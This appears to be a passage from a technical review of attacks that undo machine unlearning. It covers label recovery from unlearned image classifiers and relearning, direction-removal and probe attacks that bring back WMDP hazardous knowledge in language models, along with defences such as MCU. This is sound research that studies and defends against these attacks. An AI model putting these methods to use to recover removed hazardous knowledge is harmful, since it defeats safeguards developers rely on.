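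The closed-source attack repeats only these two steps. In the open-source version, the attacker also uses the improved student to make a second selection and trains the unlearned model on it. Each model then provides better labels for the other. At the end, the closed-source attacker reads the recovered labels from the student, while the open-source attacker reads them from the repaired unlearned model.

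The selection can find correct labels even when neither model's top answer is right, because it compares images within a class. Suppose the pool has three images and $K = 1$:

| Image | "Cat" probability, unlearned model | "Cat" probability, student | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten cat | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0600 |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0050 |
| Truck | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Both models assign the forgotten cat image a probability of less than one in three of being a cat, but the attack still picks it as the best example of one. If unlearning lowers the probability of "cat" by a similar factor for every image, the model's top answers change but the ranking of images by that probability doesn't, and the attacker can reverse the change.

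### Experiments and results

The team used four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Pet-37 (cat and dog breeds) and Flower-102 (flower species). In each one, they chose five classes and made the model unlearn a random half of each class's training images.

| Dataset | Training images | Forgotten images | Attacker's pool | Unlearned model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 12,500 | 22,500 | EfficientNet | EfficientNet |
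| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1,250 | 11,250 | EfficientNet | EfficientNet |
| Pet-37 | 3,680 | 250 | 3,919 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Flower-102 | 3,074 | 224 | 1,244 | Swin-T | ResNet-18 |

They attacked gradient ascent (GA) and seven other unlearning methods:

- Random labelling (RL) trains the model on the forgotten images with random labels.
- Fisher forgetting (FF) and influence unlearning (IU) estimate how the forgotten images affected the weights, and adjust the weights accordingly.
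- Boundary unlearning (BU) shifts the borders between classes to imitate a retrained model.
- L1-sparse unlearning (L1-SP) pushes many weights to zero.
- SalUn, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, introduced, applies random labelling to only some of the weights, usually the half with the largest gradients on the forget set. It also trains on retained data.
- UNSC changes the weights only in directions that should leave the model's behaviour on retained data alone.

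The original models labelled all of the forgotten images correctly. The next table gives the percentage correct after unlearning, after the closed-source attack and after the open-source attack, in that order. UNSC doesn't support the Swin-T architecture.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Pet-37 | Flower-102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF | 14.2 → 19.5 → 72.6 | 9.4 → 21.4 → 68.6 | 22.4 → 38.8 → 90.4 | 23.5 → 31.2 → 48.2 |
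| RL | 15.3 → 32.8 → 35.1 | 8.6 → 53.7 → 89.8 | 33.2 → 88.4 → 96.0 | 15.0 → 56.7 → 98.8 |
| GA | 26.7 → 35.8 → 50.9 | 20.1 → 27.0 → 68.2 | 22.4 → 52.0 → 95.2 | 23.9 → 35.2 → 70.9 |
| IU | 9.0 → 9.6 → 75.9 | 20.1 → 25.6 → 96.7 | 20.0 → 44.8 → 93.6 | 29.1 → 36.4 → 72.5 |
| BU | 8.2 → 50.7 → 87.7 | 25.4 → 42.3 → 97.0 | 8.4 → 85.6 → 96.0 | 34.0 → 47.8 → 97.2 |
| L1-SP | 15.4 → 23.1 → 33.8 | 19.9 → 25.8 → 76.4 | 19.6 → 44.0 → 92.0 | 32.4 → 53.8 → 93.5 |
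| SalUn | 11.7 → 61.5 → 99.7 | 22.7 → 35.8 → 94.5 | 12.8 → 71.2 → 94.8 | 26.7 → 42.9 → 91.5 |
| UNSC | 3.1 → 51.3 → 92.1 | 20.9 → 37.2 → 98.5 | 30.4 → 66.0 → 97.6 | – |
| Average | 13.0 → 35.5 → 68.5 | 18.4 → 33.6 → 86.2 | 21.2 → 61.4 → 94.5 | 26.4 → 43.4 → 81.8 |

The open-source attack did better in all 31 cases, but its advantage varied a lot. With random labelling on CIFAR-10, it was only 2 percentage points ahead. With IU on the same dataset, the closed-source attack recovered almost nothing, while the open-source attack recovered three-quarters of the labels. IU had damaged that model so badly that it labelled only 10.5% of the test images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Most of what the model had learned was still recoverable from its weights, although a customer using it through a closed-source service might reasonably conclude that it had lost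 everything.

### Which steps do the work

Sui and colleagues also tested the attack with some of its parts removed. The table shows the percentage of forgotten Pet-37 images labelled correctly.

| Method | Unlearned model | Student, imitation only | Student, imitation and selection | Unlearned model after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF | 22.4 | 16.8 | 38.8 | 90.4 |
| BU | 8.4 | 12.8 | 85.6 | 96.0 |
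| SalUn | 12.8 | 10.8 | 71.2 | 94.8 |
| UNSC | 30.4 | 32.0 | 66.0 | 97.6 |

Imitation alone barely helps, because the student copies the unlearned model's mistakes along with its correct answers. It could even lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, where a student that only imitated the SalUn model classified 2.7% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 11.7% for the SalUn model itself. Nearly all of the closed-source attack's success comes from ranking images within each class and training on the highest-ranked ones.

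The team always added the parts in the same order, so the experiment doesn't show whether the open-source attacker needs a student. That attacker could rank images by the unlearned model's own probabilities, train the model on the top-ranked ones and repeat. Comparing this simpler attack with the full one would show how much the student contributes.

### Whether access explains the gap

The settings listed in the paper's appendix make the two versions harder to compare. On both CIFAR datasets, the closed-source attack used a selection fraction of $\tau = 0.60$ and the open-source attack used 0.05. For CIFAR-10, this means the closed-source attack selected 1,350 images per class and the open-source attack selected 113.

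The closed-source attack selects 1,350 images per class, which guarantees mistakes. The pool contains 3,500 images of each class that the developer partly deleted, but only 1,000 of each untouched class, such as ships. At least 350 of the images selected as "ships" therefore can't be ships. Many of these are probably forgotten images, which make up more than half of the pool. The closed-source student therefore trains on wrong labels for some of the images that determine its score. The open-source attack doesn't have this problem because it selects only 113 images per class.

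On CIFAR-100 the numbers are 68 and 6, and the pool has at least 100 images of every class, so every selection could be correct. But the 68th-best candidate for a class is less likely to be correct than the 6th. The CIFAR ablation has the same flaw, because its last stage both changes the selection fraction and trains the unlearned model.

Sui and colleagues don't say whether they chose the fraction that worked best for each version. If they did, they compared two attackers at their best, which is reasonable to measure. But a real attacker wouldn't have the labels to check which fraction works best.

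Pet-37 offers a cleaner comparison because all the listed settings are the same in both versions except the learning rate for the open-source attacker's extra training. (On Flower-102, the selection fraction is also the same, but the student's learning rate differs, and the final answers come from a ResNet in one version and a Swin-T in the other.) On Pet-37, the average rises from 61% with closed-source access to 94% with open-source access. This 33-point gap is about as large as the one on CIFAR-10, so the selection fraction can't fully explain the open-source attack's advantage. The paper doesn't report the number of training epochs, so that could still differ between the versions.

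The gap between the closed-source and open-source attacks on Pet-37 also depends heavily on the unlearning method. For random labelling and boundary unlearning, the closed-source attack was within about 10 points of the open-source one, so keeping the weights private gave very little protection. For IU, the gap was 49 points.

Even with identical settings, the closed-source attacker gets answers from the student, while the open-source attacker gets them from the repaired unlearned model. Only the unlearned model was ever trained on the forgotten images with their correct labels. The open-source attacker may succeed because the selected labels are better, or because the attacker is repairing a model that already has most of the necessary knowledge. The student's accuracy at the end of the open-source attack would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports only the repaired model's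 accuracy.

#### The student's starting weights

Sui and colleagues don't say whether the student started from random weights or from weights already trained on other images. The starting weights could make a large difference to the closed-source results. In *Black-Box Forgetting* (2024), a ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of 39.9% on CIFAR-10 when it started from random weights and 60.5% when it started from pretrained weights. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 11.2% and 26.0%.

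The accuracy of the original Pet-37 model is some indirect evidence of pretraining. It labelled 89.5% of test images correctly after training on only 3,680 photographs of 37 breeds, which would be very hard from random weights. If the student began with the same kind of weights, they may already have held a good deal of information about the forgotten classes before the attack started. The usual public weights for ResNet-18 come from training on ImageNet, which has classes for beagles, basset hounds and Japanese spaniels (another name for the Japanese Chin), three of the five breeds that the Pet-37 model had to forget.

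If the student was pretrained, the closed-source scores partly measure what it learned in pretraining, and so overstate how much knowledge the attack recovered from the unlearned model. This wouldn't make the attack less practical, because a real attacker can download pretrained weights too. An informative baseline would be to train the same student on a few hand-labelled pictures per class, without using the unlearned model.

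### What a retrained model would score

The biggest gap in the evaluation is that it doesn't include a retrained model. Half of each affected class stays in the training data, so a model retrained without the forget set would still learn from 2,500 CIFAR-10 cats and should classify most of the deleted ones correctly. Fan and colleagues measured this with a ResNet-18. It labelled 94.8% of the deleted images correctly after retraining without a random 10% of CIFAR-10, and 92.1% after retraining without a random 50%. Both figures are within about half a percentage point of its accuracy on test images, as expected, since a retrained model has been trained on neither the deleted images nor the test images.

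The original models' test accuracy is therefore a rough estimate of how accurately retrained models would classify the forgotten images. It is 83% on CIFAR-10, 64% on CIFAR-100, 90% on Pet-37 and 94% on Flower-102. These figures are probably a little high because retraining uses fewer images of the affected classes. They may also be too high or too low because the five chosen classes may be harder or easier than average.

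None of the 31 closed-source results reaches this level. On this evidence, the closed-source attack mostly repairs damage that the unlearning methods did to the affected classes. A perfectly unlearned model would probably have given the attacker better labels without any attack.

The open-source results are more worrying, because 21 of the 31 are above the estimate. On CIFAR-100, the repaired models labelled 86% of the forgotten images correctly on average, but only 58% of the test images. The attack handles both groups the same way, and a model that had never trained on the forgotten images should do about equally well on each. The gap suggests that the unlearned weights still held information about the particular images the developer deleted. A comparison with test images from the same five classes would show whether those classes are just easier.

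In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues included the missing control, a model retrained without the forget set. When the forget set is a random sample of aeroplane pictures, the retrained model labels nearly all of them correctly, so high accuracy after an attack proves little. They then chose unusual aeroplane pictures. The retrained model recognised fewer than half of these, and further training on the retain set didn't change that. Several unlearned models started near the same level, but the same further training brought them to almost 100%. This suggests that unlearned weights can retain information about specific images, though the attacker in this experiment has the retain set, which the attacker in Sui and colleagues doesn't need.

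Even when a developer deletes an entire class, an attack's results need to be compared with its results on a model retrained without that class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) tests an attack that tries to restore a class from released weights without using any images. The attack feeds random vectors into the model's final layer, relabels the ones the model is least sure about as the forgotten class, and retrains only that layer. On CIFAR-10, this raised SalUn's accuracy on the forgotten class from 8% to 81% on average, but it also raised the retrained model's accuracy from zero to 33%. On CIFAR-100, SalUn reached only 36% while the retrained model reached 47%, so SalUn's result there doesn't show that it failed to forget the class.

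### Whether precise unlearning is easier to reverse

Sui and colleagues conclude that more precise unlearning is easier to reverse, which they summarise as "precise forgetting, easy recalling". They call a method precise if it removes the target images without damaging the rest of the model, and give SalUn and UNSC as examples. In their explanation, a damaged model gives the student many wrong labels, while a precisely unlearned one is a good teacher for everything except the forgotten images.

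The closed-source CIFAR-10 results partly fit this. The attack gained the most against SalUn and UNSC, and the least against FF and IU, which had ruined the model. But UNSC was not precise either, since it had reduced test accuracy from 83% to 19%. Gradient ascent kept the highest test accuracy of all eight methods, 50.5%, yet the attack gained only 9 points against it.

The pattern is weaker on the other datasets. The largest closed-source gains on forgotten images were for random labelling on CIFAR-100 and Flower-102, and for boundary unlearning on Pet-37. Random labelling preserved test accuracy best on two of these datasets, so the idea has some support. The attack may also gain more against random labelling because its techniques were designed to remove this kind of error. SalUn, which had the largest gain on CIFAR-10, also uses random labels.

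It is also doubtful that any of the CIFAR-10 models unlearned precisely. A model that kept its accuracy on the five untouched classes and got every image in the other five wrong would score about 42% on the test images. SalUn scored 48.6%, so it had apparently lost most of its ability to recognise the affected classes, when it should have forgotten only half of their training images. In Fan and colleagues' own tests, SalUn models labelled 97% of the forgotten images correctly after unlearning 10% of CIFAR-10 and 92% after unlearning half of it, close to the retrained model both times. Sui and colleagues started from a SalUn model that labelled only 11.7% of the forgotten images correctly. They appear to have applied the method much more aggressively, so their results may be a poor guide to how SalUn performs when used as its designers intended.

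It seems safe to conclude at least that an attacker who can only query a model learns very little if unlearning wrecks its outputs. The same damage gives little protection once the weights are public, as IU shows. For open-source access, how far the weights have moved may matter more. Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned models whose weights were farther from the original's generally resisted further training better, and that L1-sparse unlearning was among the more resistant of the existing methods. Sui and colleagues similarly suggest that L1-SP makes recall harder because it changes the weights so much. SalUn leaves about half of the weights unchanged, which may be why the attack restored it so completely on CIFAR-10.

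The evidence for this is mixed too. L1-SP was the most resistant method on CIFAR-10 but allowed 92% recovery on Pet-37 and 93.5% on Flower-102. Random labelling resisted recovery almost as well as L1-SP on CIFAR-10, although Siddiqui and colleagues found it very easy to reverse. Measuring how far each method moved the weights in these experiments would test this directly.

### What the attacker needs

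Both versions of the attack require the forgotten images and the unlearned model's probability for every class. The selection ranks images by these probabilities, and a service that returned only its top label would leave out most of that information. The attacker also needs other images of the same kind to compare with the forgotten ones in the ranking.

The closed-source attacker has to send a lot of queries. Each imitation pass uses new blends, so every pass over the CIFAR-10 pool takes about 22,500 queries. The selection step takes another 22,500, but only once, because the unlearned model never changes in this version and the attacker can save its outputs. A provider might notice this much traffic or charge a lot for it, whereas the open-source attacker runs everything privately.

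The attacker doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. The team used the SGD optimiser for unlearning and AdamW for the attack. On Flower-102 they attacked a Swin-T with a ResNet student, so the architectures don't have to match either. They didn't repeat these tests with a matching optimiser or architecture, so the results show that a mismatch doesn't prevent the attack, but not whether it weakens it.

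The requirement that the attacker have the forgotten images is much more restrictive. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* describes an attack that avoids it by using the unlearned model to generate an example of each class. The model is usually confident about the examples for retained classes and much less confident about the one for the forgotten class. The attacker can therefore identify which class the developer removed, but can't use this attack to label a particular image.

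The attacker in the experiments also had an unusually good collection of images. Forgotten images made up 56% of the pool on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Pet-37, whereas a real attacker may have only one or two forgotten images. Selecting the same number of images for every class works best when the classes are about equally common, and an attacker with unlabelled images can't easily check whether they are.

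Someone who has one of these photographs can usually label it by looking, for example as a cat or a truck. The attack would be more useful for images that an ordinary person couldn't label by sight, such as a medical scan labelled with a diagnosis or a face labelled with a name. None of the four datasets is like that, although the one with 102 species of flower comes closest.

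## Recovering knowledge from released weights

Someone who downloads an unlearned language model can keep training it, delete parts of its internal computation, read the activations that pass between its layers, and choose how a question is split into tokens. Few customers of a hosted service can do these things. Someone with the weights can also round them to a lower precision, which sometimes brings back forgotten answers. Researchers have studied further training, or relearning, the most. It doesn't require the original model and may require little or none of the forgotten data.

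### The 2024 test on WMDP

In an early version of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning could undo their unlearning method, then called CUT. (The published version presents RMU in its place.) Before any attack, CUT looked very effective, lowering the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity ones, where guessing would give 25%.

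The fine-tuning test used Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr was made from, instead of Zephyr itself, which was hard to train on plain text. After CUT was applied, training the model on computing texts until the loss stopped falling restored its cybersecurity score.

The paper is inconsistent about which texts were used. The main text mentions the retain corpus, which covers subjects such as databases and operating systems, but the caption of the results graph mentions the forget corpus, which covers offensive security. Recovery with the retain corpus would suggest that the knowledge had survived in the weights, whereas the model could have simply relearned it from the forget corpus. CUT fails to protect released weights in either case, but the difference is crucial for judging whether it removed any knowledge.

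### Telling recovery from new teaching

As with image classifiers, the cleanest test is to attack a retrained model in the same way, but retraining a large language model from scratch is far too expensive.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether an attacker recovers unlearned facts from the weights or learns them from the training data. The test uses unlearned facts that can't be inferred from one another, split at random into a training part $T$ and a test part $V$. The attacker trains only on $T$, so if accuracy on $V$ rises, the information must have come from the weights.

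The standard behind this test is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the mutual information between the two is zero:

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0.$$

Seeing a model's weights after unlearning should not help anyone guess the unlearned fact. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had unlearned the founding year should not be predictably different.

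Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The developer unlearned the facts from ordinary sentences, and the attacker trained on 628 of them as four-option questions and was tested on another 157. Their main results cover unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material. They measured success by

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

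The original model gets the same training, so an improvement that comes only from practice with the question format doesn't count as recovery.

Three datasets covered facts the model learned in its main training: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing alone scores 25%. For example, if the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the way from the guessing score to the original score.

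Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On questions about event dates, the attack recovered most of the forgotten answers even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%.

The fourth dataset paired random names with random birth years, which Deeb and Roger first taught to the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, and guessing alone would give at least 25%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach their facts by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more robust than it is. However, one dataset is weak evidence for a general rule, and other studies have recovered TOFU facts fairly easily.

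The birthdays also allowed two checks of the attack. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% after training on $T$, so the attack taught it very little about $V$. The team then built a model that certainly still held the facts, by teaching them to the first half of its layers and unlearning them only in the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten birthdays from 98% to 35%, and training on $T$ quickly raised it to 83%, which shows that the attack can find facts that are still hidden in a model.

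A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering the facts in $T$ might not help recover those in $V$. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

### Relearning from part of the forget set

The attacker in Deeb and Roger's experiments has four-fifths of the forgotten facts. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the Hu and colleagues in earlier sections) tries to recover specific words from a more limited sample.

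In an experiment on the TOFU benchmark, researchers used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 unlearn 200 questions about ten invented authors. They chose one book by each author and withheld every question that mentioned it from the attacker. The attacker trained the unlearned model on some of the remaining questions, then asked it for the missing title. In one example, the unlearned model completed a list of an author's books with the wrong title, "Tensor Law". After training on questions about another of his books, it gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan", which the attacker's data didn't contain.

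In a second test, Llama-2-7B had unlearned material about Harry Potter. The attacker then trained it on excerpts from the novels that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". After this training, the model could again name Hermione Granger as the character who campaigns for house-elves' rights.

The attack recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time on both datasets when the developer had unlearned only lightly. It became less successful as unlearning continued. On TOFU, training for more than 40 steps reduced its success against every version of the model.

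The TOFU result is the more informative of the two because nobody could guess the title of an invented book, and the title appeared only in the fine-tuning data that the developer tried to remove. Llama-2-7B's pretraining data, by contrast, must have included a great deal about Hermione Granger. The attack shows that the model could still produce her name, but so could a version without the experiment's fine-tuning.

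An attacker could also carry out relearning through a service that fine-tunes a model for its customers, so the attack threatens some models whose developers never release the weights.

### Relearning from related public text

An attacker may know the subject of the forgotten data without having any of it. Hu, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned a model until it had memorised passages from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then made it unlearn them. After they trained it on general facts that GPT-4 had written about the main characters without quoting the novels, the model again completed sentences from the book word for word.

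Nobody could work out how a particular sentence ends from a character's date of birth, so the wording must have come from the weights. However, the team had deliberately made the model memorise the text, and a passage that appeared once or twice in a model's main training data might be harder to recover.

They ran a similar test on WMDP with public background articles, after removing anything that directly answered the test questions. They then asked 70 of the questions without the multiple-choice options, and a language model rated how relevant each answer was. In one example, the score was 8 before unlearning, 1 after it, and 8 again after relearning. An answer can be relevant and still be wrong, however. Deeb and Roger counted correct choices, so their results are firmer evidence that hazardous knowledge survives unlearning.

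### Relearning from retained data alone

Siddiqui and colleagues tested an attacker who has only the retain set. In their experiment with unusual aeroplane pictures, described in the previous section, ten more epochs of training on that set raised accuracy on the 500 forgotten pictures from about 50% to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%.

The contrast was similar when the 500 unusual pictures came from all ten classes, so it cannot be explained merely by the model becoming more likely to label strange objects as aeroplanes. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-100, on higher-resolution photographs and with a larger network.

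The attacker here has no forgotten data but needs a lot of other data, and the choice of that data matters. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the team replaced the retain set with test images, which the model had never trained on. Anyone can download the retained images if the model was trained on a public collection, but a hospital's retained records may be as well protected as its deleted ones.

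### Unrelated text and sentence structure

The benchmark BLUR compared training texts of high, medium and low relevance to the forgotten knowledge, and its results suggested that more relevant text revives more of that knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that the comparison was unfair. BLUR measured recovery after one pass through each set, and the sets differed in size, so the larger ones gave the model more training steps.

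When they repeated the experiment with an equal number of steps for every set and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "lorem ipsum", a mock-Latin filler text, worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

The filler result suggests that almost any training can partly undo the damage from unlearning, but it doesn't show how many facts came back. The score measured how closely the model's wording matched the original model's answers. Unlearning can leave a model producing nonsense, and such a model could gain points just by writing normal sentences again.

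#### The experiment on sentence structure

Yoon, Hong and colleagues suggest that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic. They measure structure by the edit distance $d$, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}.$$

"Born in Rome" and "Born in Oslo" differ in four of twelve characters, so their similarity is 0.67.

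Their main experiment used a version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned ten TOFU authors. The target questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. The attacker trained on one of two sets:

| Training set | Example of a question | Similarity to the target questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same authors, other questions | In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born? | 0.23 |
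| Other authors, same kind of question | What is the full name of the author born in Taipei on this date? | 0.45 |

With all three unlearning methods, training on questions about other authors restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors recovered nothing, while questions about other authors restored names within a few training steps. They restored all the names after unlearning with SCRUB, which trains the model to produce outputs on the forget set that differ from those it produced before unlearning.

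The questions about the same authors contain the names the attacker wants, but training on them didn't teach the model to answer the target questions. One reason may be that they go from name to birthplace, the reverse of the target questions, and language models often fail to reverse a fact they have learned. The two sets therefore differ in direction as well as sentence structure. Rewording the target questions about other authors while keeping their direction would show which difference explains the result.

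The same explanation is less convincing for BLUR's results. In the Harry Potter test, the three training sets had similarities of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 to the target questions. Differences this small could explain almost any pattern of recovery.

#### How a sentence pattern can bring back a name

Gradients explain why training on one text can restore another. Let $g_T$ be the gradient for the target questions and $g_R$ the gradient for the attacker's data. A small training step on the attacker's data changes the loss on the target questions by approximately

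$$\ell_T(\theta - \eta g_R) - \ell_T(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle g_T, g_R\rangle.$$

Training on other data also lowers the loss on the target if the two gradients point in similar directions. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that the gradients were much more closely aligned for questions with the same structure.

They also looked at which words unlearning had suppressed. Nearly all the forgotten answers begin with a phrase such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. As unlearning went on, the loss rose more on this shared opening than on the names, so the model had largely learned not to start the sentence. Training on other authors taught it to start the sentence again, and it then produced the forgotten name.

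This suggests that paraphrasing the target questions in many ways before unlearning them is a simple defence. No single pattern then accounts for most of the change, and the model has to suppress the names themselves. With paraphrased questions and 50 steps of unlearning, the same attack recovered nothing. The model also kept more of its other knowledge because it needed fewer steps to forget. Its word-overlap score on retained questions was 0.41, compared with 0.10 without paraphrasing, although the probability score for retained answers was still only 0.06.

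The attack in that test used the original sentence pattern, which the paraphrased forget set no longer followed closely. An attacker could also try several patterns. TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary prose and larger for standard forms such as medical records.

### Why unlearning is easy to reverse

Besides finding that unlearned models close to the original are easier to restore, Siddiqui and colleagues followed a straight line between the two models,

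$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and measured accuracy along the way. Between the original and the retrained model, accuracy collapsed in the middle. Between the original and a model unlearned with SCRUB, it didn't, so further training could travel back without passing through worse models. Distance predicted resistance better than this barrier did.

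Their defences move the weights away from those of the original model. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set to repair the model, and another directly rewards distance from the original weights during unlearning. Both resisted relearning much better than existing methods, but the most resistant models also had the lowest test accuracy. TAR, which other researchers designed to withstand this kind of attack in language models, added no resistance here.

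#### Dominant and minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the direction of the change instead of its size. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a representation. Across many texts, representations vary a lot in a few directions, called the *dominant components*, and very little in the many others, called the *minor components*.

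Write $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_a$ for a representation in the original model, after unlearning, and after the attack. For a component with direction $v_k$, the share of the change that the attack reverses is

$$R_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_a,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change in minor components. A simplified mathematical model of training gives the same pattern:

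$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 t},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $t$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the attack has reversed 95% of the change in the first, it has reversed only 3% of the change in the second.

*Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU) uses this by removing the dominant directions from the representation before calculating the unlearning loss:

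$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k.$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average representation, and $K$ is the number of directions removed. The loss then acts mainly on the minor components that remain.

The team used Deeb and Roger's attack, training on 80% of the forgotten facts and testing on the other 20%. The table gives the percentage of forgotten questions answered correctly after unlearning and then after the attack. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that makes the outputs of certain layers differ from the original ones. CIR is an existing technique that removes dominant directions from the training steps.

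| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Event dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
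| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The full combination left accuracy after the attack only 1 to 7 points above guessing, and the models kept nearly all of their general knowledge. On the cybersecurity task, for example, the MMLU score was 64.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

CIR contributed more to this than MCU did. MCU alone lowered accuracy after the attack by less than 4 points in five of the six comparisons. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered it by 12 to 29 points, and then adding MCU lowered it by another 3 to 9. CIR also works by avoiding dominant directions, so its success supports the explanation even if it makes MCU look less important.

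Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between accuracy before and after the attack, but this measure makes MCU look better than it is. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR reduced the gap on the cybersecurity questions from 17.0 to 5.7 points. Half of that reduction came from a higher score before the attack, which had been below the level of guessing without MCU.

There is better evidence that the choice of directions matters. Removing the same number of directions at random, or from the middle of the ranking, left accuracy after the attack about where it was without MCU. Only removing the dominant directions lowered it.

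An attacker who trains longer and more carefully may still recover more knowledge. In the formula, every component returns to its original value if the attack lasts long enough. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice the training signal along minor components is too inconsistent for this to happen.

### Attacks on representation misdirection

CUT and RMU are *representation misdirection* methods, which push a model's representations of the material to be forgotten towards a chosen target. Researchers have attacked these methods in several ways that require access to the weights, with very different results.

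A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from the model's internal states. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half, where they did only slightly better than guessing. They took this as evidence that CUT does more than hide the knowledge. They also used the weights to guide an automated search for a string of characters that would make the model answer. On two questions, the search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

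The LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that removing a single direction $v$ from a representation $h$, which leaves $h - \langle h, v\rangle v$, substantially raised RMU's accuracy on WMDP biology questions. With NPO, it recovered 64% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. General knowledge stayed the same, and removing random directions had no significant effect. The same procedure showed no confirmed recovery for GradDiff.

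| Attack | Method attacked | What the attacker needs besides the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Li and colleagues | CUT | Half of the test questions, with answers | Slightly better than guessing |
| Guided search for a prompt, Li and colleagues | CUT | The question and the start of an answer | No answer on two questions |
| Removing one direction, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* | RMU | A way to identify the direction | Substantial rise in accuracy |
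| Training on other forgotten facts, Deeb and Roger | RMU | 628 forgotten facts | At least 88% of the original accuracy |

Deeb and Roger point out that probes can read only what appears in a model's internal states, and the weights may hold knowledge that never appears there. Probes also fail on RMU models that people can still trick into answering. A model's resistance to probes or to one search method is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

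The training objective itself suggests why removing one direction can work. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, study a version in which the unlearned representation of a forgotten text should equal the original representation plus a fixed vector:

$$h_u = h_o + c\,v.$$

With a random $v$, this lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 25.6% and its MMLU score by 2.5 points. But if training achieved this target exactly, an attacker could recover the original representation by subtracting $c\,v$. CUT has the same kind of target and changes only three layers, so the later layers would then process the recovered representation as the original model did.

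In practice, training does not fully reach the target, and RMU's target is $c\,v$ alone, without the original representation. The argument therefore applies less directly to RMU, but removing a direction still worked against it.

The choice of vector also affects how the model behaves on other tasks. When Dang and colleagues used a direction associated with truthful answers, WMDP accuracy still fell to 28.2%, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. Side effects like this might help an attacker infer which direction the developer used.

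### Changing how the text is split into tokens

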